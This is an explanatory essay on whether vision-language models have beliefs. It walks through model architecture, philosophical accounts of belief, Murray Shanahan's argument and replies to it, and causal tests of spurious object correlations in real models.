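# Do vision-language models have beliefs?

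## What is a vision-language model, and what would it mean for one to believe something?

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes pictures and text as input and produces text, or a score for how well a picture and a text match. Most people have encountered one in an AI assistant that answers questions about photographs. These models also write captions, transcribe receipts, extract figures from charts and operate other software from screenshots. When one produces the sentence "There is a dog in this picture", people readily say that the model thinks there is a dog. Whether that could be literally true depends on how the model produced the sentence and on what it means to believe something.

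### From a photograph to a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides the usual design into three parts: a visual encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers; a language model, which produces the text; and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. For example, a user might give the model a colour photograph of a dog beside a wooden kennel and type "What is in this picture?"

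The photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google DeepMind. The picture enters at 896 by 896 pixels, or about 2.4 million numbers. The encoder cuts it into 4,096 square patches (64 rows of 64), each 14 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a transformer, the type of network that language models also use. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other vectors into each one. A vector that first described a patch of brown fur can therefore come to encode that the fur belongs to an animal and that a kennel stands next to it.

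The program then averages the vectors for each 4 by 4 block of neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 vectors. It multiplies each of these by a learned matrix, so that the results have the same length as the vectors inside the language model.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector. The picture's 256 vectors, called visual tokens, join the vectors for the user's question in a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the language model's input just as word vectors do.

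From this sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the answer. Suppose the answer so far runs "There is a", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.71, "brown" 0.12 and "wooden" 0.06, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The program around the network picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. At every step the network computes the same quantity:

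P(next token | picture, text so far)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at these steps. If v stands for the visual tokens, x for the question, and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer, this product is P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) × …. The same formula applies when the picture is a chest X-ray and the answer is a radiologist's findings, as in *CWCD* (2026).

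This formula conditions each new token on the text so far as well as on the picture. Once "dog" is part of the answer, all later tokens depend on it, whether or not there is a dog. If the random draw had produced "wooden" instead, the answer would have begun with the kennel. The same network can therefore give different answers about the same photograph on different runs.

Newer models vary the first half of this route. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, describes patches of 16 pixels and a choice of between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens per picture. One of the models, Gemma 4 12B, has no separate encoder. Instead, a single matrix multiplication turns raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into input for the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) locates the encoder's work in that model's early and middle layers. The model's output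 kept depending strongly on the vectors at the picture's positions through layer 22, close to the midpoint.

Engineers have not settled how much of the old encoder a model needs. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared designs trained from scratch on the same data with the same total amount of computation. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as one trained separately beforehand. A model with no parameters reserved for vision did worse on questions about pictures, even with as many extra parameters as the encoder would have had. Most current models still start from a separately trained encoder, but *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward training on pictures and text together from the start. It is therefore becoming less accurate to describe these models as language models with vision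 added later, though they still output a probability for the next piece of text.

### Models that only give a score

Some vision-language models produce no text. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024) calls them contrastive models, and the best-known is CLIP. It has one encoder that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for captions. Its makers trained it on 400 million picture-caption pairs from the web so that each picture's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the same batch. Given our photograph and a list of captions, CLIP returns a similarity s for each caption. A standard formula turns these similarities into shares that add up to one. The share of caption i is exp(sᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(sₖ/τ) over all captions k on the list, where τ sets how sharply the best match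 stands out.

This share is a poor candidate for a belief because it depends on which captions are on the list. If the only captions are "a dog" and "a giraffe", the model may well give "a dog" a share of nearly 100% for a photograph of an empty kennel. SigLIP, a later contrastive model, avoids this problem because its training treats each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. But matching a picture isn't the same as being true of it. "Guess who wants a walk?" matches a picture of a dog very well, but it is neither true nor false because it asserts nothing.

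The score might be more belief-like when it controls something, as in a photo library that files every picture above a certain score under "Dogs". The philosopher Fred Dretske considered a similar case in nature, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is, but Dretske did not think the bacteria had full-fledged beliefs. In his view, belief requires an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He treated the question of how rich the set must be as one of terminology. The photo library's indicator was learned, but it is one number with one effect. A bare score is at most an ingredient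 of belief. Engineers build the encoders from scoring models into generative models, as with the SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3. The generative models are more serious candidates for having beliefs because they produce sentences that can be true or false.

### What training fixes and what use leaves open

A network's weights are the numbers it learns, and the largest Gemma 4 model has about 31 billion of them. Training starts with pretraining, in which a program runs the network on a huge number of examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a generative model, the loss at each step is −log P(correct next token | picture, text so far). If the next word of the caption in the training data is "dog" and the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.71, the loss is about 0.34 (using natural logarithms). If the model gave it 0.05, the loss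 would be about 3.0. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that visual tokens do not enter the loss, so at this stage the picture matters only insofar as it helps the model predict words.

Pretraining compares a vision-language model's output with a caption about the picture, and often another model wrote that caption. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's Qwen Team collected captions from the web and used an earlier vision-language model to rewrite them to be fuller and more fluent (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

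Qwen3-VL was also trained in stages. The team first trained only the small network between the encoder and the language model, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more, and added a stage for very long inputs. Next came fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective dataset, in this case about 1.2 million examples of instructions with good responses. After that, the team trained the language model to imitate a stronger one, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the program scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more probable.

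After training, the weights ordinarily stay the same while people use the model, and in that sense the model is frozen. (Engineers also call a part of a model frozen when they hold it constant while they train the rest, as the Gemma Team did with the vision encoders of Gemma 4.) Each new picture or question still produces new vectors in every layer. Earlier turns of a conversation remain in the input and shift the later probabilities. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the text so far. If the user adds, "Look again, the dog is made of plaster", the next answer may change even though the weights have not. The correction is gone in a new conversation unless something outside the network has stored it.

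In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model from the system that contains it. The bare model is the trained network alone, which maps an input to probabilities for the next piece of text. The deployed system also includes whatever runs around the network, such as the loop that manages the dialogue, a memory, search tools, cameras, and perhaps human checkers. For example, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL to request an image search when a picture shows something unfamiliar. The network only writes the request, and other software runs the search and adds the results to the input. The deployed system may therefore have properties that the bare model lacks, so the question "Does the model believe it?" is ambiguous until we specify which of the two we mean.

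### What a belief is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines belief as the attitude we have, roughly, whenever we take something to be the case, so in philosophy the word covers far more than creeds and convictions. The thing we take to be the case is a proposition, which is what a sentence and its translation into another language both express. People can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. For example, one person hopes that the dog is in the garden, another doubts it, and a third believes it.

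It is easy to misidentify the proposition that a vision-language model's answer expresses. Suppose somebody has edited our photograph so that the dog has five legs. "The dog in the picture has five legs" is then true, and we can check it by looking carefully at the picture. "The dog that stood in front of the camera had five legs" is a false claim about the scene photographed, and checking it requires evidence of how the picture was made. "Dogs have four legs" is a claim about the world in general. It remains true whatever the picture looks like, so the picture is hardly relevant to checking it. If the model answers "It has four legs", it could be making an error about the picture, describing the scene correctly or stating general knowledge, and we cannot tell which from the wording.

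The standard of correctness for a belief is truth. If I believe the dog is in the garden and it is not, I have made a mistake, whereas if I only want it to be there, my desire is unsatisfied but I have made no mistake. Many philosophers think that a state that did not count as defective when false would not be a belief at all.

This standard separates belief from several related states. It doesn't apply to supposing, since one can suppose for the sake of argument that the dog has run away, and reason from that, without going out to search for it. By contrast, *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an encyclopedia entry from cognitive science, describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, which we treat as true wherever they are relevant. Perceiving usually leads to belief but doesn't always, since a cardboard dog still looks like a dog to someone who knows it is cardboard. For this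 reason, a vector inside a network that carries information about a dog might be closer to a perception than to a belief. Knowing requires more than believing, because the proposition must be true and the believer must not have simply made a lucky guess.

A belief also doesn't have to be conscious at the moment. People still believe that they have heads while they are asleep or thinking about lunch. Philosophers call such beliefs "standing" and call a belief "occurrent" when it is consciously in mind. Some philosophers tie belief to a disposition to feel conviction, and on their view a system without feelings could not believe anything. On most of the accounts below, we can ask whether a system has beliefs without first settling whether it is conscious.

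Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure from 0 to 1. A token's probability is the probability of a wording, so it should not be treated as a credence. The 0.71 for "dog" after "There is a" is not 71 per cent confidence that a dog is there, because some of the remaining probability goes to continuations such as "brown dog" or "wooden kennel with a dog beside it", which also imply that a dog is there. Asking "Is there a dog?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" comes closer to measuring a credence, but getting from the probability of the word "Yes" to confidence in a proposition still requires an argument.

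### Three accounts of believing

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something. According to representationalism, to believe that there is a dog is to have an internal state with that content, which one can use to draw inferences and to work out how to get what one wants. Merely having the information is not enough. A representationalist would therefore look inside the network for a state that represents the dog and affects a wide range of outputs accordingly.

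Dispositionalism explains belief mainly in terms of what the believer tends to do. Someone who believes there is a dog in the garden will tend to say so when asked, act as though there were one, and be surprised to find there isn't. Many current dispositionalists also include tendencies to feel and reason in certain ways. The mechanism that produces these tendencies matters less. Dispositionalists would therefore judge a vision-language model by the whole range of its behaviour. A model that reported a dog in the garden, then said in the next sentence that the garden had no animals in it, would fit the pattern of belief poorly.

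Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour and make sense of it as rational. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as designed (the design stance), or ascribe beliefs and desires to it and work out what a rational agent with them would do (the intentional stance). For Dennett, a system is a believer if its behaviour is hard to predict from the first two stances but falls into simple patterns from the third, and there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs. He accepted that a good enough chess computer would count as a believer.

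Whether artificial systems count as believers has long depended on which of these accounts one accepts. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a strongly dispositionalist view or in a derivative sense. But large language models may also count as believers on representationalist views, if their internal representations are complex enough.

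### The loose sense and the full sense

In everyday speech, people ascribe beliefs to machines. Shanahan's example is "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which uses belief in a loose sense, as a convenient shorthand for a process whose details the speaker doesn't know or need. He argues that this is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to reason with the phone. He contrasts it with belief "in the full sense", which we ascribe to people without the caveat that we are speaking loosely. He asks whether we still want to use the word once we have learned how the system works, and doesn't commit himself to any one account of what belief is, or to a hidden fact that would settle the matter. He does hold that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can update its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.

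Shanahan borrows Dennett's term "intentional stance" for the loose way of talking, but he and Dennett disagree about when a system has beliefs. The phone is an easy case for both, because a faulty position signal explains what it displays and the design stance is enough. When the design stance is not enough but talk of belief still predicts a system's behavior well, Dennett would say that the system believes, while Shanahan would still ask what connects its words to the things they are about. This is why he doubted whether vision-language models with frozen statistics of pictures and text have beliefs in the full sense.

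## Why has it been argued that such models do not believe in the full sense?

Shanahan first argues that text-only chatbots do not believe in the full sense, and then considers whether adding images would change that conclusion. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks BOT, a fictional chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might reasonably say that both of them knew, but Shanahan asks whether they knew in the same sense.

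Bob has abilities that we take for granted in people. He understands that Alice wants to find something out and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask somebody who knows the region, or debate it with her. BOT consists of a bare model and a dialogue loop. The loop adds a hidden preamble before Alice's question. This preamble introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample exchanges. The model then computes what text is likely to come next in such a transcript.

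### Likely words and known facts

On Shanahan's account, someone who gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. The model also completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and it supplies "the Shire" to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model's basic operation is the same in all three cases, but the completions are very different for us, because Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and the nursery rhyme hardly states a fact at all.

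Shanahan therefore thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model knows where Burundi is. It might know which words usually follow which, but knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with the nursery rhyme. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as "knowing that twinkle twinkle little", because that phrase doesn't make sense.

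The example shows that knowing a likely word is different from knowing a fact, but something that predicts words might still do so by knowing facts. A geography teacher can fill in the blank after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" because she knows where Burundi is. Shanahan considers a version of this objection, that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He replies that such mechanisms could not in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the bare model can't check its words against anything outside itself. He accepts that the model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but people who say that Wikipedia knew about Burundi don't mean it literally. The nursery rhyme therefore adds little to his argument, which depends on the model's lack of access to the world.

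### Updating on evidence

It makes sense to ask whether BOT as a whole has beliefs, because it takes part in conversations. Shanahan still answers no, because he holds that a believer must be able to update its beliefs on evidence from the shared world.

This condition applies to the believer as a whole. Bob may never check his belief about Burundi, and he may hold on to it stubbornly, but it still counts as a belief because Bob is the sort of creature that finds things out and changes his mind. BOT is not, so on Shanahan's view it can have no beliefs about the world, true or false.

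Shanahan concedes that belief-talk would be more compelling if engineers connected BOT to Wikipedia and edited the model's weights whenever it got a fact wrong. It would be more compelling for the system as a whole, though, since the bare model inside would still only predict sequences. He also gives another reason for hesitation. When Alice looks up Burundi, the change takes place in an animal that uses language and shares a world with other language users. Our expectations about what believers will do come from this shared background, which is missing when we deal with BOT. A system could satisfy the updating condition without having anything like Alice's history.

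### A picture in place of the world

Shanahan asks whether a picture supplied by the user could give the model the external standard it lacks. The picture might "stand in for an external reality" against which to assess what the model says. He can imagine a system for which talk of belief would be "less problematic". It would generate hypotheses about a picture, check them against the picture, perhaps by consulting a human, and then fine-tune its language model not to make statements that turned out to be false.

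He objects that most vision-language systems don't work like this. They depend on frozen models of the joint distribution of text and images, that is, of which texts and pictures tend to occur together. (Strictly, the generative models described earlier compute only the probability of text given a picture, but this doesn't affect his argument.) In his view, the relation between the picture and the model's words is therefore mere correlation, whereas the relation between the world and human words is causal. He grants in a footnote that the computation inside the model has causal structure, but he finds no causal relation between the words and the things they are about.

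His example is a picture of a dog. If the model responds with "This is a picture of a dog", there is no guarantee that its words have to do with the dog rather than with something that often accompanies dogs, such as a kennel. The model may also report a dog when the picture shows only a kennel.

Training alone may not remove the problem. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 training pictures with a kennel also show a dog, and the model has to predict "dog" or "no dog". A model that responds only to kennels can give "dog" a probability of 0.95 on all these pictures, which gives an average loss of about 0.20. A model that recognises dogs can bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours recognising dogs, but only because of the five empty kennels. Without them, both models could reach the same loss, so training would favour neither.

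This passage makes two separate objections. The model's words may depend on the wrong feature of the picture, and because the model is frozen, a mistake doesn't lead to a lasting correction. Either problem can occur without the other. A frozen model might respond to dogs and ignore kennels, while a model that engineers retrain every night might still confuse the two. The demand for a guarantee is also too strong, because human perception doesn't offer one either. A person who sees a cardboard dog from across the street may well believe it is real. It would be fairer to ask how reliably the model's words depend on the dog, and what happens after a mistake.

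When Shanahan published the paper in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2024, he left this passage almost unchanged but softened the text around it. He added that crediting a basic chatbot with real beliefs would imply that it was answerable to external reality, which it cannot become merely by exchanging text with a user. He then suggested that outside data sources, visual input or a body might overcome this limitation. He now called the word "belief" a little less misleading for a system that consults outside sources.

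### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system has beliefs about the shared world, in the full sense, only if it can update its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare model only predicts which text is likely to come next, so by itself it has nothing against which to measure its words.
3. A dialogue loop lets the system hold a conversation but gives it no access to the world.
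4. A picture could make up for this only if the system's words depended on what the picture shows, as ours depend on the world, and if the system corrected its mistakes.
5. In most vision-language systems the model is frozen, and its words merely correlate with the picture.
6. So in most vision-language systems, adding pictures does not satisfy the condition in premise 1, and it is prudent not to take talk of their beliefs literally.

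Shanahan doesn't state premise 4, but it is needed to connect frozen weights and kennels with belief, and it fits the better system he imagines. He concludes cautiously that whether the worries apply depends on how a given system works, and that it "might be prudent" not to take such talk literally. He never claims that a vision-language model could not have beliefs. Premise 5 is about the systems of 2022, and his examples were two early models, ViLBERT and Flamingo. Weights still usually stay fixed during use, but many deployed systems can now search for more information before they answer.

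### A claim about a word

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he says language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing. He places the paper in the tradition of the later Wittgenstein, who approached philosophical problems by looking at how people use words. Many readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. He rejects this reading and regrets some of the sentences that invited it. For example, he had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he would now write "cast as".

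He then arranges systems in a hierarchy and says the need for caution about the word "belief" lessens with each step up. The bare model is at the bottom, and the chatbot, which adds the dialogue loop, is one step above it. Models that take pictures as well as text come next, followed by systems that can also retrieve web pages or run code, and finally by systems that control a robot or an avatar in a simulated world.

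For Shanahan, talk of belief belongs first of all in situations where a person engages with the world, finds something out, and adjusts what she does and says. He calls this the word's original home. For example, if somebody asks you whether a pot across the room is full of water, you can walk over, look into it, and report what you see. A simple chatbot can't do this. A vision-language model may well describe the water correctly from a photograph, but somebody else had to take the photograph. If the pot has been emptied since then, the model can't find out unless it gets a new picture.

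The clarification changes the objection to ascribing knowledge to the bare model. In 2022 the objection was that doing so confused facts with likely words. Now it is that belief is bound up with behaviour, and the bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. The clarification treats visual input as one step closer to the pot of water, and doesn't mention frozen weights or mere correlation when discussing models that take pictures. This makes the argument easier to defend, since it no longer depends on a sharp contrast between correlation and causation, but it leaves open how cautious we should be about ascribing beliefs to a vision-language model.

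### Is it "just" next-token prediction?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, dispute premise 2, the claim that a bare model only predicts text. They accept that engineers train language models to predict the next token, but deny that this is all the models do. They point out that if we insist on the lowest level of description, we should say that the model only multiplies numbers. We still describe it as predicting words because training shaped the multiplication for that purpose. But then we need a reason to stop at that description instead of moving to a higher-level one.

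They first argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but children began to play with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds, making it a toy. The makers of WD-40 developed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has altered the basic product for that purpose, so on this argument its function is still just to displace water. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh because, after the first stage of training, engineers train them further to answer questions, give advice and so on.

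Their second argument is that token prediction alone can't explain what a model does well or badly. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball well and another gives good baking advice. Both predict tokens, so something else must explain why the first is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just next token" view with the view in biology that evolution is only about genes. Genes are what organisms copy and pass on, but biologists also need to study how genomes and whole organisms are organised. Similarly, a model puts sentences together one token at a time, but it can do so only because it has learned how tokens relate to each other across whole sentences and paragraphs, and an explanation of what it does needs to include that structure.

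In his original paper, Shanahan had already argued that fine-tuning on human feedback slightly skews the distribution the model has learned, so that we are now asking which likely words the raters would also approve of. He added that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. He and his critics therefore disagree about whether training history can make a model more than a predictor. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that Play-Doh became a toy, and WD-40 remained a water displacer, because of their histories.

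If Grzankowski and colleagues are right, a vision-language model trained to answer questions about photographs has the function of answering them. When it reports a dog that isn't there because the photograph shows a kennel, it fails at that function, even if its words were statistically likely. Its answer can therefore be wrong by some standard, as a belief must be able to be. But a bathroom scale can also be wrong about someone's weight, and it doesn't have beliefs. Moreover, further training often rewards answers that satisfy users, which need not be the true ones. Grzankowski and colleagues set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning and do not argue that models have beliefs. Their argument undermines the dismissive reading of premise 2 but does not affect premise 1 (the need to update on evidence).

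*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats the slogan that these models are "just next-token predictors" as accurate about the mechanism but misleading about systems that contain it. One of its examples is GeneGPT, a language model that can query biomedical databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, whereas models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This supports Shanahan's hierarchy, since he too holds that the case for belief improves when tools give a system access to more than its own text.

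### Going whole hog

Others reject the argument more thoroughly. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers when we ask it what the capital of France is. Someone who answers a question has normally understood it and knows the answer, and whoever knows something believes it. Cappelen and Dever treat these connections as evidence, not as definitions. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand is likewise strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent.

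They object that premise 2 commits what they call the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A critic might add that token prediction fully explains everything a chatbot does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that chatbots understand them. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

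Cappelen and Dever also reply directly to Shanahan's premise 1, pointing out that many people are dogmatic and fail to update their beliefs appropriately, yet still have beliefs. This is true, but the premise requires a background ability to update. A man who ignores all evidence about vaccines still notices when it starts to rain and takes an umbrella. It would be much harder to ascribe beliefs to someone who never adjusted to anything.

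They challenge premise 3, the claim that a dialogue loop gives no access to the world, with a conversation about marbles. The user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has picked one at random. ChatGPT puts its confidence that the marble is red at 99.9 per cent. When the user adds that the marble is small, the figure drops to zero. The conversation shows that ChatGPT can work out what follows from new information, which looks like updating. People do learn much of what they know by being told, but it is less clear that ChatGPT has responded to evidence about the world, since it could have given the same answers if there had been no bag, as in a maths textbook exercise.

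Cappelen and Dever answer this kind of worry by arguing that text connects a chatbot to the world, much as our sense organs connect us to it. The people who wrote the training text were writing about real things, and a user who describes his marbles passes on facts about them. Cappelen and Dever also deny that a believer needs several independent sources of evidence, since someone who doubts one person's testimony can ask for more testimony. But this is less reassuring when the same user provides all the chatbot's testimony, because any further testimony may repeat the first mistake.

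Their reply also applies to premise 5. Dogs stood in front of the cameras that took the training pictures, and people who saw the dogs wrote many of the captions. So a causal chain connects dogs to the model's use of the word "dog", and the relation is not mere correlation if that means causes play no part. But this chain doesn't establish whether the model is responding to the dog or the kennel in the photograph it is given.

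The deepest disagreement is about whether to start from people's judgments about what has a mind. Cappelen and Dever hold that these judgments have an accuracy they would put at well over 99 per cent, and that people's judgments about chatbots therefore deserve a great deal of trust. But until recently, everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a person. If people respond to fluent conversation, they would have been right nearly every time, and their record would tell us little about chatbots, which might be fluent without having minds. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But those creatures usually talk and act like people, so the fictional cases don't separate minds from fluency either. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with them that traditional philosophy has anthropomorphic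 assumptions built into it, but also sees such assumptions in people's judgments about chatbots, which makes those judgments weaker evidence.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That seems right here, since more examples of good answers would strengthen Cappelen and Dever's case but would not persuade someone who thinks a good answer counts as evidence of belief only when the speaker could have gone and checked it.

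### Does a word's original home settle the matter?

We often extend words to new kinds of things. People spoke of birds flying long before there were aeroplanes, and we now say without any caveat that aeroplanes fly. But we don't usually say that submarines swim, although they too move through water under their own power. We could not have predicted this difference from the words' original uses. Even if we first spoke of beliefs in describing people who walk over to pots, that alone doesn't show that we can speak of beliefs only in describing them.

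Cappelen and Dever recommend deliberately extending mental words, using the idea of an aim as their example. Philosophers have explained why the heart aims to circulate blood by appeal to evolution, and why a juicer aims to extract juice by appeal to its designer. Neither explanation fits a trained network well, but training, like evolution, keeps what scores well and discards what doesn't. They conclude that we should widen the notion of an aim to include what training produces, and that refusing would be unacceptably anthropocentric. Someone could make a similar proposal about belief.

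Storrs-Fox's *How To Think About Large Language Models* reports on an Oxford colloquium where two commentators responded to Shanahan. The philosopher Anita Avramides asked exactly what kind of participation in our world chatbots lack, since without an answer we can't tell whether a future system might have it. She also warned that we should not "sell our words cheap" by applying them to systems that are merely good enough. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam pointed out that chess computers really play chess and suggested that a language model might really know things.

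Shanahan's 2022 paper ends by saying that the arrival of "exotic, mind-like entities" might change how we use words like "believes", or lead us to invent new ones, and that we may have to live with these systems for a long time before we know how best to talk about them. If his claim is about how people use the word, it will be out of date once enough people say without any caveat that chatbots believe things. He would still have a practical objection, that the word leads people to expect abilities the system lacks.

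I think this practical objection is the better part of the argument from the word's original use, because it gives us something to look for. When a woman says the pot is full and we take her to believe it, we expect that she would have said something else if it had been empty. We also expect her not to put it under the tap, and to look again if we express doubt. The more of these expectations a system meets, the weaker the case for withholding the word, however far the system is from the word's original use. We can test a vision-language model on the simplest of them by emptying the pot, leaving everything else in the photograph the same, and seeing whether the answer changes.

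## Is the link between picture and words only a correlation?

Emptying the pot to see whether the answer changes tests for cause and effect. Shanahan's objection that a model's words merely correlate with the picture is also about cause and effect. As he words it, the objection is wrong for an ordinary photograph.

A causal chain leads from the dog beside the kennel to the word "dog". Sunlight reflects off the dog and passes through the camera's lens. The sensor turns the light into pixel values, from which the model computes its internal vectors and then a probability for "dog". If the dog had wandered off before the shutter opened, every later step would have used different numbers.

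In his footnote, Shanahan distinguishes the causal structure of the computation from a causal link between words and things. The two do differ, since a computer can run the same computation on a made-up picture. But when the picture is a photograph of a dog, the computation is the last step in a causal chain that began with the dog. A drawing of a dog may have no such chain, because the artist may not have drawn it from any particular dog.

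The link between picture and word can be causal even though the model learned the word from pictures and captions that happened to occur together. A thermometer maker can mark the scale by noting how high the liquid stands at known temperatures, which is a record of correlations. When somebody later uses the thermometer, the height of the liquid depends causally on the temperature.

The worry about the kennel remains. Light from the kennel and the grass also reached the sensor, so they are among the causes of the pixels too. Being part of the word's causal history is therefore too easy a condition to meet. Shanahan complained that nothing guarantees a connection with the dog "in particular". That complaint is about whether the word depends on the dog, meaning that the model would have said something else if the dog had been absent and the rest of the picture the same.

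### A model that is right nine times in ten

Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 pictures (the numbers are invented):

| | Kennel | No kennel |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 450 | 50 |
| No dog | 50 | 450 |

Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 450 show a dog and a kennel, 450 show neither, 50 show only a dog and 50 show only a kennel. A model that says "dog" exactly when it sees a kennel is right about the first two groups, so it scores 90 per cent. It says "dog" for nine out of ten pictures with a dog and one out of ten without, which is a strong correlation. But if somebody erases the dog from the 450 pictures that show both, the model still says "dog" for all of them, and if somebody erases the kennel instead, it says "dog" for none.

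We can write the test as the difference the dog makes while the kennel stays as it is:

Effect of the dog = P(says "dog" | do(dog present), kennel fixed) − P(says "dog" | do(dog absent), kennel fixed)

For the kennel model, the effect of the dog is 1 − 1 = 0 when there is a kennel and 0 − 0 = 0 when there isn't. For a model that recognises dogs perfectly, it is 1 in both cases. Swapping dog and kennel in the formula gives the effect of the kennel, which is 1 for the kennel model and 0 for the perfect one.

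The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which here means putting the dog in the picture or taking it out. Comparing the pictures with dogs to the pictures without would mix up the two influences, because nine out of ten dogs in this collection come with a kennel. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation to define the influence of objects that usually appear together.

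We can't tell which model we have from overall accuracy, because accuracy depends on the mix of pictures. With 250 pictures in each cell, the kennel model would be right only half the time. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise criticizes existing tests because they often report errors in total, without separating answers based on the object from answers based on its background.

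### What the answers depend on

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) filled in the four cells for real models, using COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. For each kind of object, they had the language model GPT-4 propose things that often accompany it, and an object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly each companion appeared. They took the 100 photographs where the companion was most evident and the 100 where it was least evident, and asked each vision-language model, in three different wordings, whether the object was there. For each object, they reported the companion that made the most difference. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, averaged over kinds of object.

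| Model | Object and companion | Object only | Companion only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

None of these is a kennel model. Subtracting the third column of figures from the first, and the fourth from the second, gives the effect of the object, which is between 66 and 90 percentage points. The effect of the companion is between about 7 and 20 points. These subtractions are rough, because an object's strongest companion could differ between the photographs that contain the object and those that don't, and because the photographs in different cells differ in more than the companion. A typical companion would have a smaller effect, since the figures describe each object's most misleading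 one.

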